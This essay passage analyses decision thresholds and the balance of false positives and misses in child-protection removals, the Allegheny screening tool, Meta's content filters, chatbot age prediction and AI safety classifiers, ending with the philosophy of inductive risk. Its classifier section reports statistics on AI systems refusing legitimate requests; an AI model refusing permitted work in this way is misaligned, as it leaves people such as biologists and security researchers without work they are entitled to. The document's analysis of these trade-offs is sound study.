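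Other results suggest that agencies also lowered the threshold for removal. Courts permanently ended parents' rights in a smaller share of removals than before, so the average removed child was probably at less risk. Whether six removals are too many to prevent one injury admission depends on how removal affects the children. Earlier studies that Heath cites found that removal harmed older children in borderline cases and helped younger ones. The figure of six is also only an association, because agencies changed other practices after a death.

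Removals rose by 12.7 per 10,000 Black children and 4.0 per 10,000 white children, which widened the gap between the two rates by 31 percent. The relative increases were similar, at 17 and 15 percent. *A Reality Check on Family First*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Font and Drake, shows how much the choice of measure matters. If removal rates fell from 10 to 1 per 1,000 Black children and from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 white children, the difference would shrink by 90 percent, but Black children would still be ten times as likely to enter care.

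Heath's stronger evidence of unequal treatment is that removals rose more for Black children than for white children with similar predicted risk. But this comparison also uses rates per child in the population. Agencies investigate Black children more often, so the rate would rise more for Black children even if agencies changed how they treated every investigated child in the same way.

### Baby P and Cleveland

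The best-known death of this kind in England is that of Peter Connelly, whom the press called Baby P. He died in Haringey, north London, in August 2007, aged 17 months, after months of abuse. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him about 60 times during those months. The public outcry came 15 months later, in November 2008, when a trial ended and newspapers could report the details. The Sun collected more than a million signatures calling for the staff involved to be dismissed. Ed Balls, the children's secretary, ordered the removal of Haringey's director of children's services, a decision the Court of Appeal later ruled unlawful.

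Local councils in England must apply to a court to take a child into care against the parents' wishes. They made about 6,500 applications in the year to March 2009 and 8,800 the next year, a rise of 36 percent. Applications began to surge when the publicity began, rather than when Peter died, which fits Heath's finding that agencies react to scrutiny. Some of the rise was probably a recovery, because higher court fees and a new procedure had reduced applications in the spring and summer of 2008. Applications then kept growing, to more than 14,000 in 2016–17, so the threshold did not move back for years.

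The Cleveland affair of 1987 moved the line the other way, against removing children. Within a few months, two paediatricians at a hospital in Middlesbrough, in the county of Cleveland, diagnosed sexual abuse in 121 children. They relied heavily on a physical sign, although nobody had reliably measured how often it appears in children who have not been abused. Social workers took many of the children from their parents under emergency orders that could last 28 days. Parents organised, the local member of parliament took up their cause, and courts sent most of the children home.

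A public inquiry led by a judge, Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, concluded in 1988 that the sign was a reason for suspicion but not proof by itself. It did not decide how many of the children had been abused, so the number of false positives remains unknown. The Children Act 1989 then cut the basic length of an emergency order to eight days and made it easier for parents to challenge one. Parliament was also responding to earlier deaths, such as that of four-year-old Jasmine Beckford in 1984, where inquiries had criticised social workers for doing too little.

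The sequence from Beckford to Cleveland to Baby P fits Hammond's prediction that the victims of each error push the threshold in turn. But the push towards fewer removals after Cleveland needed unusual conditions. Dozens of families in one area had the same complaint at the same time and could find one another. Parents whose child is removed in an ordinary case are usually alone and often poor, and the law may forbid them to discuss it publicly.

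Connolly and Doolan, in *Responding to the deaths of children known to child protection agencies*, argue from New Zealand's experience that political responses to reviews of such deaths can make agencies averse to risk. Legislators can also write a specific response into law. One American governor signed "Benji's Law" in April 2026, after a campaign that included a petition and testimony to legislators. According to Child Welfare Monitor, a blog that generally favours stronger intervention, the law applies when a professional required to report abuse reports one of four risk factors in the family of a child aged one or younger. Officials have 12 hours to check the claim. If it is true, they must see the child immediately, whatever else they know about the family.

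### Racial differences in the threshold

Thresholds can differ between groups even without a scandal. Mumpower and McClelland also applied their signal detection analysis of referrals to racial groups in California in 2010. In the table, the wide definition of maltreatment includes children in danger but not yet harmed, and the narrow one does not. A higher threshold means people require more evidence before making a referral.

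| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals per 1,000 children | 116.7 | 47.6 | 39.6 |
| False positives per 1,000 | 94.1 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Misses per 1,000 (wide definition) | 27.0 | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| d′ (wide) | 1.18 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| Threshold (wide) | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| d′ (narrow) | 2.87 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| Threshold (narrow) | −0.13 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Under the wide definition, the system distinguishes maltreated children from others about equally well in all three groups, but it uses a much lower threshold for Black children. If it applied the threshold it uses for white children to them, referrals would fall from 117 to 45 per 1,000, with 62 fewer false positives and 10 more missed cases per 1,000 children.

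A lower threshold doesn't by itself show that people weigh the errors differently. The estimated rate of maltreatment was 50 per 1,000 for Black children and 29 per 1,000 for white children, and a higher base rate lowers the best threshold even if the errors are weighted the same way. Mumpower and McClelland calculated how much worse a miss would have to be than a false positive to justify each threshold. For the wide definition, they reported that a miss was treated as 8.4 times as bad as a false positive for Black children, 7.3 times for Hispanic children and 6.4 times for white children. But their formula and published rates give about 7.8 for white children. With that correction, a single ratio would explain nearly all of the difference in thresholds.

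The narrow definition gives very different ratios of 60, 17 and 14. The 60 depends on an estimate that the system missed only 1.4 harmed Black children per 1,000. If the true rate of harm were 10% higher than estimated, the ratio would drop to about 28. Mumpower and McClelland had to apply national estimates of maltreatment to California, so an error of that size is quite possible. They also note that race adds little to predictions of maltreatment once researchers account for poverty.

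Teachers, police officers and other professionals make more than half of all referrals, so agencies don't control much of the threshold for referral. Baron, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, studied why some schools report more suspected maltreatment than others. Differences in skill at recognising maltreatment explained more than twice as much of the variation as differences in preferences, and schools that reported more tended to be more skilled. A high referral rate is therefore weak evidence of a low threshold. In the paper's simulations, policies to reduce or equalise reporting rates generally did more harm than good, because more high-risk cases went unreported.

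### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began using a statistical model to help screen reports of maltreatment in August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. County hotline staff decide whether to investigate other reports. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) shows that staff dismissed 52 percent of these other reports between 2010 and 2016. Staff could look up a family's records in other county systems, but the county could not ensure that they did so or that they gave the records consistent weight.

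The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the probability that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. It does not predict abuse, which is much harder to measure. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped this second prediction in late 2018, partly because repeated reports can come from a custody dispute (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*).

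A model trained to predict removals is partly predicting the agency's own decisions. Suppose a publicised death led investigators to remove more children during the years covered by the training data. Each extra removal would count as a true case, even if the child had been safe at home. If the extra removals were concentrated in certain kinds of family, the model would learn to score such families higher.

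To produce the scores, the developers ranked past cases by predicted probability and divided them into 20 equal groups. A child scores 20 if the model's estimate falls in the range of the top 5 percent of those cases, and 18 or more if it falls in that of the top 15 percent. The score is therefore a rank rather than a probability, and fewer than half of the children who score 20 are later removed.

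Screeners see one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score, which raises the share of families above any cutoff. If 15 percent of children scored at least 18 and siblings' scores were unrelated, 39 percent of families with three children would have at least one child above the cutoff. Siblings' scores are related, so the real effect is smaller. When the second version was introduced, the county put the share of referrals in its high-risk group at 24 percent.

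Staff must investigate a referral if the highest score is at least 18 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, unless a supervisor overrides the rule and explains why in writing. The first version already had a category for mandatory investigation, but the county had no matching rule for low scores until November 2018, when it began recommending no investigation if the highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. That rule covered only 4 percent of referrals. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven.

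Screeners can reject a recommendation to dismiss a report more easily than a recommendation to investigate one. They can investigate a low-risk family without a supervisor's approval, but dismissing a high-risk report requires a written justification with a supervisor's name on it. If a child then dies, that document shows who decided not to investigate. Kentucky judges became more lenient when the state recommended leniency, which suggests that such differences can affect decisions even when they add no information about the case.

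Staff previously had to visit any household with a child aged six or under before dismissing a report about it. When the county introduced the tool, it also lowered that age to three, although it added visits in some other situations, such as a fourth report in two years with no previous investigation. Children aged four to six therefore lost an automatic check, and their protection depended more on the score and the screener's judgement.

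County officials and the developers chose the rules together, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The county had sought outside comments and commissioned an ethical review before launching the tool. The ACLU argues that such rules are policy decisions and were made without meaningful democratic oversight.

### What the evaluations found

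Vaithianathan and colleagues checked the scores against hospital records, which do not depend on the agency's decisions. Children in high-risk referrals had 1.7 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury and 1.5 times the odds of one for an injury suggesting abuse. The researchers used cancer visits as a comparison, because maltreatment should not cause cancer. The link with cancer visits was weak for children overall, but among children who were not Black, the high-risk group had 1.7 times the odds of one. The scores may therefore reflect poor health or frequent contact with services as well as danger at home. They were also less closely related to injuries among Black children.

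The ACLU used county data from 2010 to 2014 to examine how the design affected different families. When it scored children individually, Black children and other children received most scores at similar rates. When it applied the household rule, 33 percent of households with a Black member fell into the high-risk group, compared with 20 percent of other households. Differences in the number of children did not explain the gap.

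Juvenile probation records had little effect on the model's accuracy. Removing them lowered the area under the ROC curve only from 0.739 to 0.737. It would also have reduced the share of families with such records in the high-risk group by over 10 percent. These records covered 27 percent of households with a Black member and 9 percent of others. Keeping them therefore added false positives among families who had them for almost no gain in accuracy, at least as measured by the area under the curve.

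*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared the tool with the human decisions it was meant to improve and reached a more favourable conclusion. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. Before the county introduced the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. After that, the gap narrowed by 2 points. Among referrals with the same score, it narrowed from 5.9 points to 3.2.

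Much of the change came from referrals with the highest scores, where staff began investigating more white children. The racial gap in removals within three months of an investigated referral also fell, by about 3 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues don't claim that these changes made children better off, since that depends on which investigations and removals were necessary.

These findings are compatible with the ACLU's. A tool can improve on the staff's earlier decisions and still produce racial disparities that a different design would reduce. According to the ACLU, an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues found that screeners kept disparities smaller by not always following the tool's scores.

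Randomised trials can separate a tool's effect from other changes that may have happened when it was introduced. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, Grimon and Mills (2022) gave child welfare workers access to a risk score for randomly chosen cases. Access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries and narrowed racial gaps in contact with the agency. Having the score seemed to let workers focus on other details of the allegation, which would mean that they distinguished high-risk from low-risk cases better with the score than without it.

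*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not detectably widen. Reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer lived with the parents who had been reported.

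The most relevant evidence for choosing a cutoff comes from *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025), which compares children just above the score that triggers an investigation by default with children just below it. The two groups should otherwise be almost identical. Those just above had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the next two months, apparently because of the investigations rather than removals. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail. These results suggest that lowering the cutoff slightly would protect some children, but they do not show how far to lower it, because the benefit may shrink as the agency investigates safer families.

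### Do fewer removals cost lives?

The number of American children entering foster care fell from about 252,000 in fiscal 2019 to 171,000 in fiscal 2024, as officials in both parties came to favour keeping families together. In Indiana, entries halved between 2017 and 2023. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues attribute this mainly to a higher threshold for removing children, because reports of maltreatment had not fallen and fewer families were receiving help at home.

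The state told the US Senate that children had also become safer, citing a fall in repeat maltreatment. But that measure counts only cases that investigators substantiate, so it falls if they start requiring more evidence, even if parents behave as before.

Some newspapers and child advocates say more children are dying because fewer are being removed from their homes. Edwards, Fong and Apel (2025) tested that claim in *Foster Care and Child Maltreatment Mortality Rates in the US*, using 3.4 million foster care records and 24,108 deaths that states attributed to maltreatment between 2010 and 2023. They examined whether deaths rose in a state when fewer children there entered foster care, after adjusting for national trends, poverty, unemployment, education and lasting differences between states.

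Edwards and colleagues did not find that more removals were associated with fewer child deaths. One additional entry into care per 1,000 children was associated with 0.17 more deaths per 100,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.34. If removals were saving lives on a large scale, the association should be negative. The result held when they simulated various kinds of underreporting. They say that they cannot establish cause and effect, and that removal may still protect some groups of children.

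*The “logic” behind America’s massive child welfare surveillance state* (2026), a post by NCCPR, an advocacy group for keeping families together, argues that removing more children after a death is ineffective because such deaths are rare. Maltreatment kills about 2,000 American children a year, according to official figures. Even if the true number were twice as high, about one child in 20,000 would die this way each year. So when an agency reacts to a death by removing many more children, those children are unlikely to include one who would otherwise have died.

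This base-rate argument is correct but incomplete, because agencies do not choose children at random. Heath found that the extra removals after a publicised death were concentrated among the children at highest predicted risk. These removals may also prevent serious but non-fatal injuries.

Cohen's *How did peer reviewers let this one get by* sets out the objections to the study, including comments by several academics. The most serious is that states usually report a death in the year when officials attribute it to maltreatment, which may be up to seven years after the child died. The study therefore partly compares a year's removals with deaths from earlier years. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers of the Allegheny tool, and Sarah Font point out that if states respond to deaths by removing more children, removals and deaths would be positively associated even if removals save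 lives. Heath's results show that agencies do remove more children after publicised deaths.

States also changed how they count maltreatment deaths. North Carolina's total rose from 64 to 111 in one year after the state began including deaths that child protection investigators had substantiated. Maryland found it had been reporting every death it investigated, and now believes that 173 children died of maltreatment between fiscal 2020 and 2023, not 285. Simulating underreporting can't fully address this objection unless the simulation reproduces how each state's counting rules changed.

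Very young children account for about four-fifths of the deaths but less than half of foster care entries. Entries fell by 49 percent among 17-year-olds but by only 18 percent among infants. Much of the decline was therefore among children who were unlikely to die of maltreatment, which would hide an effect on infants.

Recent national totals have not resolved the argument. NCCPR (2026) replied in a later post that there was no evidence that agencies were 12 percent more likely to overlook deaths in 2024 than in 2022. But even if states overlook no more deaths than before, a total can fall because they change their definitions or correct mistakes. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* concludes that changes in state policy and practice affected the latest figures too much to show whether maltreatment had really declined. The same problem weakens the claim that earlier increases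 proved that leaving more children at home was dangerous.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect could go undetected in the data. If one in every 1,000 children whom agencies no longer remove died as a result, 81,000 fewer entries a year would mean about 81 additional deaths, or 4 percent of the official total. In the study by Edwards and colleagues, that effect would appear as 0.1 fewer deaths per 100,000 for each additional entry per 1,000. Their confidence interval rules out an effect of that size only if states' reactions to earlier deaths have not pushed the estimate upwards by more than that.

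Heath avoids some of these problems by using death certificates and comparing the same places before and after a publicised death. Deaths from accidents and homicide among children under ten did not detectably change when removals rose. The confidence interval rules out an effect larger than about one death prevented for every 110 additional removals, but an effect of one for every 1,000 is well within it.

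Removal may also increase a child's later risk of death. NCCPR cites a Swedish study in which children placed in foster care were more than four times as likely to die by age 20, most often by suicide, as similarly maltreated children who stayed at home. Removed children have often suffered worse abuse than records show, so some of their higher risk may predate foster care.

If one in every 1,000 children removed under a lower threshold would have died at home, the agency would remove 999 who would have survived for each life it saved. The case for these removals would depend largely on whether foster care left those 999 better or worse off.

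## Do the same pressures reach content filters and chatbots?

On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the automatic filters on Facebook and Instagram would need "much higher confidence" before removing a post. Nobody outside the company had to approve the change. A false positive here is a removed post that broke no rule, and a miss is a post that breaks the rules and stays up. In the video, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025), Zuckerberg called the change "a trade-off" because Meta would catch less harmful material but remove fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

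Meta does not publish its thresholds. Deseret News (2025), reporting on Zuckerberg's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, gives the example of a filter that flags a post when the probability that it is terrorist content reaches 90 percent. Under the rule for the best threshold, that setting implies that one wrongful removal is nine times as bad as one miss, and raising it to 95 percent would imply that a wrongful removal is 19 times as bad.

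Besides changing the threshold, Meta narrowed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Zuckerberg told Rogan that the old rules had banned the opinion that women should not serve in some combat roles. A filter that removes such a post under the new rules is making a mistake, although the same removal was correct in 2024. Meta also stopped scanning for less serious violations and now waits for users to report them, so even a clear violation of this kind stays up if nobody reports it.

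Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company also turned off the automated systems that made the most mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and required several layers of review before some removals. It gave some filters more signals too, which can reduce both kinds of error. Meta's figures combine the effects of all these steps, so it is impossible to tell from them how much the higher thresholds contributed.

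### The political setting

Politicians had pressed Meta in both directions. Zuckerberg told Rogan that Biden administration officials had screamed and cursed at Meta's staff to get posts about COVID-19 vaccines removed, including true ones about side effects. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, also described pressure from that administration but conceded that "the decisions we made ultimately were our own".

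By January 2025 the stronger pressure came from conservatives, who had long complained that Meta censored them. Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, had sued the company for suspending his accounts after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle the case (Miller and Madhani, 2025, *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit*).

Meta's executives linked the new policy to the election. Zuckerberg called the recent elections "a cultural tipping point", and Kaplan told Fox News that having a president who defended free expression "makes a difference". When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had caused the change, he answered "Probably", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

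These statements are good evidence that politics affected when Meta acted and how it presented the decision. They don't show that anyone in Trump's circle asked for higher thresholds. The UnPopulist, a political commentary site, quotes a New York Times report that Zuckerberg assured Trump's advisers he would not obstruct their agenda, but the quoted passage is about immigration and diversity programmes. The link between Trump and the filters themselves rests on timing and these general remarks.

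Meta also had a reason to act that was unrelated to Trump. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, which implies at least 200,000 wrongful removals daily. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, generally supported moves towards free expression "regardless of their political motivation". It pointed out that Meta's mistakes had included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, so reducing them could benefit LGBTQ+ users as well as conservatives.

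### Mistaken removals and harmful posts

Meta reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the total reduction at more than 75 percent.

A company can achieve such a reduction without making its filters more accurate. If it removes 100 posts and 15 of the removals are mistakes, then removing only 25 posts with the same precision would produce about four mistakes, or 75 percent fewer. Meta's removals fell in at least one area. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*, Meta acted on 5.8 million hateful items on Facebook in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 79 percent.

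Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is the better measure of accuracy, and it has changed less dramatically. The estimate for December 2024 implied a precision of between 80 and 90 percent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide figures, more than 90 percent on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts both at around 91 or 92 percent by the middle of 2026. Even at the improved rate for the third quarter of 2025, Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total, according to The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet.

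Meta publishes no comparable count of misses. The closest measure is prevalence, Meta's estimate of the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, with Meta's explanation for each change. The figures for late 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
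|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | Users shared more of it, and Meta was trying to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

In each report Meta described prevalence as stable in most areas and listed violent content as an exception. Meta compared only neighbouring periods in each report, so it never mentioned that the prevalence of violent content has roughly tripled since the policy changed. Some of that increase comes from changes in measurement, since Meta changed how reviewers label the samples and then began using AI to measure prevalence. The strongest evidence that reducing mistaken removals let more violating content through comes from the second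 quarter of 2025, when Meta itself attributed the increase to its effort to reduce mistakes. Meta then moved slightly back towards removing more by tightening its guidance and adjusting its detection systems, and by the end of the year prevalence had fallen somewhat.

Hateful posts are harder to track because Meta changed its definition of hateful conduct. A spokesman said the prevalence of such conduct did not rise in 2025, but posts that the new rules allow no longer count. In July 2026 an Australian royal commission on antisemitism asked Benjamin Good, a policy director at Meta, for a plausible explanation of the 79 percent drop in removals. "I truly don't know," he replied. The narrower rules, the switch to user reports and the higher thresholds would all have reduced removals, and Meta has not published figures that separate their effects. Good also testified that, before the change,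 Jewish users had complained to him that Meta's filters removed posts condemning antisemitism, so filters can harm the same community both by missing hateful posts and by removing posts that condemn them.

### What critics measured

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta might stop enforcing its rules in 97 percent of key areas. Meta did not go that far, but the group's later research suggests that abuse increased. The group analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, against politicians of both parties. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the number of threats rose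 from about 1,800 to 7,600.

Those threats are a tiny share of the comments, so they could quadruple without visibly changing Facebook's overall prevalence figures. Those figures average over everything users see, which makes them a poor measure of harm that falls on a few hundred people. But the change to the filters may not have caused the whole increase. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* notes that Meta began recommending more political content at the same time. A new president had also just taken office. Comparing Meta with a platform that kept its old policy would help separate these causes.

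Other criticism is weaker evidence about the effect of the change. The Anti-Defamation League reported in April 2026 that Instagram had failed to remove 93 percent of the hateful and extremist posts that the League's researchers had flagged. That suggests Instagram misses many such posts, but without the same test from 2024, we can't tell whether it misses more than before. 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened ‘Hateful Conduct’ Policy* describes a survey of 7,000 users from groups such as ethnic and sexual minorities, most of whom felt less safe. Advocacy groups ran the survey, and it measured how people felt rather than what they had seen.

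### Meta's filters in late 2026

Meta still reserves its automatic scanning mainly for illegal and very severe content, but it is shifting review from people to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would catch more serious violations "with fewer over-enforcement mistakes". Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June. Meta wants to automate at least 90 percent in some categories by the end of the year.

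Meta says that in its tests the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. For posts soliciting sex, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that they catch more than twice as many violations and make over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If these results hold in ordinary use, Meta has become better at telling violations from permitted posts, rather than just moving a threshold.

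Some Meta staff disagree and told the Guardian that the new systems misread nuance, especially outside English, and remove legitimate posts (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since an average improvement can hide worse results in smaller languages, just as the average error rate of British face-matching software hid its errors for Black women. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Part of that rise may be because more people know where to report a takedown.

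Political complaints about false positives now come from Trump's opponents as well. In October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against him, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta blamed an automatic security system. The same month, President Lula of Brazil complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his campaign more than his opponent's. The court ordered Meta to treat the campaigns equally or be fined about $98,000 a day.

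Meta denied favouring either candidate and attributed the problems to technical errors. It told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. This response to legal pressure makes a false positive much less harmful for the two candidates. Ordinary users got no such promise, and Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes an employee who said it had become much harder for ordinary users to reach anyone who could help.

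### Guessing who is a child

Meta kept stricter filters for teenagers and still hides bullying from them even when nobody has reported it. A company that treats children and adults differently has to decide who is a child, and many children give a false age. Chatbot developers have therefore begun to screen users by age. Their systems can mistake an adult for a minor (a false positive) or a minor for an adult (a miss).

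In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about the effects of their chatbots on children. On 16 September Raine's father testified to a Senate subcommittee. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was building a system to estimate users' ages. "If there is doubt," he wrote, ChatGPT would default to the version for under-18s.

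Altman presented this rule as a choice between principles, putting teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom. The evidence that the lawsuit and the hearing led to it is therefore mostly their close timing. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, by contrast explicitly cited news reports and questions from regulators when it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for minors. That same month, California passed a law on companion chatbots, and two US senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors and require age checks.

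OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. Users it classes as minors see less graphic violence and cannot engage in sexual role play. An adult it misclassifies can regain full access by sending a selfie or ID to Persona, an outside verification company.

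The rule about doubt favours false positives, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to restrict a user. If OpenAI restricted everyone with more than a 10 percent chance of being under 18, it would be treating one missed minor as nine times as bad as one wrongly restricted adult. OpenAI published neither the threshold nor the error rates when it launched the system. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that at one point the system had classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. There was no matching figure for adults classed as minors.

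An invented example shows why both rates are necessary. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and the age scores have a d′ of 3. A threshold that misses 12 percent of the minors would restrict 3.4 percent of the adults, or about 31,000 people. A threshold that misses only 2 percent would restrict 17 percent of the adults, or about 155,000. The company would restrict about 12 more adults for each additional minor it found.

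The selfie makes the error less harmful for adults who are willing to send one. Adults who are unwilling, or who never learn that they can appeal, remain restricted. Those who are unwilling have reason to be cautious. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal an age decision.

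Commercial pressure, by contrast, favors restricting fewer users, because paying adults resent being treated like children. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, but OpenAI later postponed the feature. It would make each failure to identify a minor more harmful, so the same age-prediction model would need a lower threshold for restricting people.

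### Blocking dangerous requests

AI developers also screen for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. A false positive here is a refusal of a legitimate request, such as a student's question about how a virus spreads.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses classifiers to screen both the user's request and the model's answer. In early 2025 it reported that a version of this system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, reported a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for a newer version. Per million ordinary requests, that is a fall from about 3,800 additional refusals to about 500.

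Even the lower rate implies very low precision, because dangerous requests are so rare. If one request in ten million is dangerous and the classifier catches it, the developer refuses about 5,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. That may still be sensible when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people. In that case, the developer has good reason to try to reduce false refusals by improving the classifier before it considers raising the threshold.

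The average is also a poor measure of the effect on the people refused most. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from someone working in biology, and all the refusals fall on that group. At an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent, the filter would then refuse half of their requests. Biologists and security researchers therefore have the most reason to complain, and they can do so effectively because they are skilled professionals who often pay for access.

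Anthropic first switched its classifiers on for a new model when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That September it said it had halved false positives since the release, and that users could continue an interrupted conversation with an older, less risky model. OpenAI made a similar arrangement for computer security in February 2026. If its filters flagged a request to its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as suspicious, OpenAI sent the request to a less capable model. Security professionals could avoid this by verifying their identity.

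Both companies said they made these adjustments to serve legitimate users while limiting misuse, which suggests that commercial pressure and their own safety policies influenced them more than politicians did. Their published explanations do not separate the commercial motive from the safety one. Verification also gives recognised professionals a higher threshold than everyone else. A researcher at a large security firm can get verified fairly easily, but a self-taught researcher with no employer may find it harder to prove she means no harm.

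## Who is entitled to set the ratio, and when is a political change to it legitimate?

One chief constable sets the threshold for British police searches of custody photographs, and Mark Zuckerberg decided to raise the confidence that Meta's filters require before removing a post. People can avoid arguing about who should have such power by calling the threshold a technical setting and leaving it to experts, but philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s whether an expert can choose a threshold without making a moral judgement.

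### The argument from inductive risk

C. West Churchman argued in 1948 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work, and Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its classic form. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

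Carl Hempel later gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner had in effect put the rule for the best threshold into words, but without the base rate. In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out that philosophers had mostly neglected base rates, and use signal detection theory to turn costs and probabilities into a precise threshold. They deliberately leave open whose values should determine the costs.

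The best-known reply is Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The doctor needs to be surer than the vet that the batch is safe, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can be wrong for one of them. If the laboratory always applied the doctor's standard, the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each user decide. HIV tests caused this kind of problem when clinics diagnosed patients using thresholds meant for donated blood.

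Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 13 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 13 percent, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that the difficulties with his own view might be fatal to it.

Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to earlier stages of research. In animal studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, researchers must choose how large a difference in cancer rates to count as an effect of the chemical. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real hazards. Officials who later receive the results cannot weigh those risks themselves, because the researchers have already done so. Opponents of the argument include Brian MacGillivray,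 who defends value-free risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument, but maintain that no formal method can settle the trade-offs in research.

### Does Jeffrey's division of labour work for machine learning?

Screening software seems well suited to Jeffrey's proposal. Engineers can train a model to give calibrated probabilities, and officials can then choose the threshold, which is what Elkan recommends for other reasons. A new government could change the threshold without altering the model, and everyone could see what it had changed.

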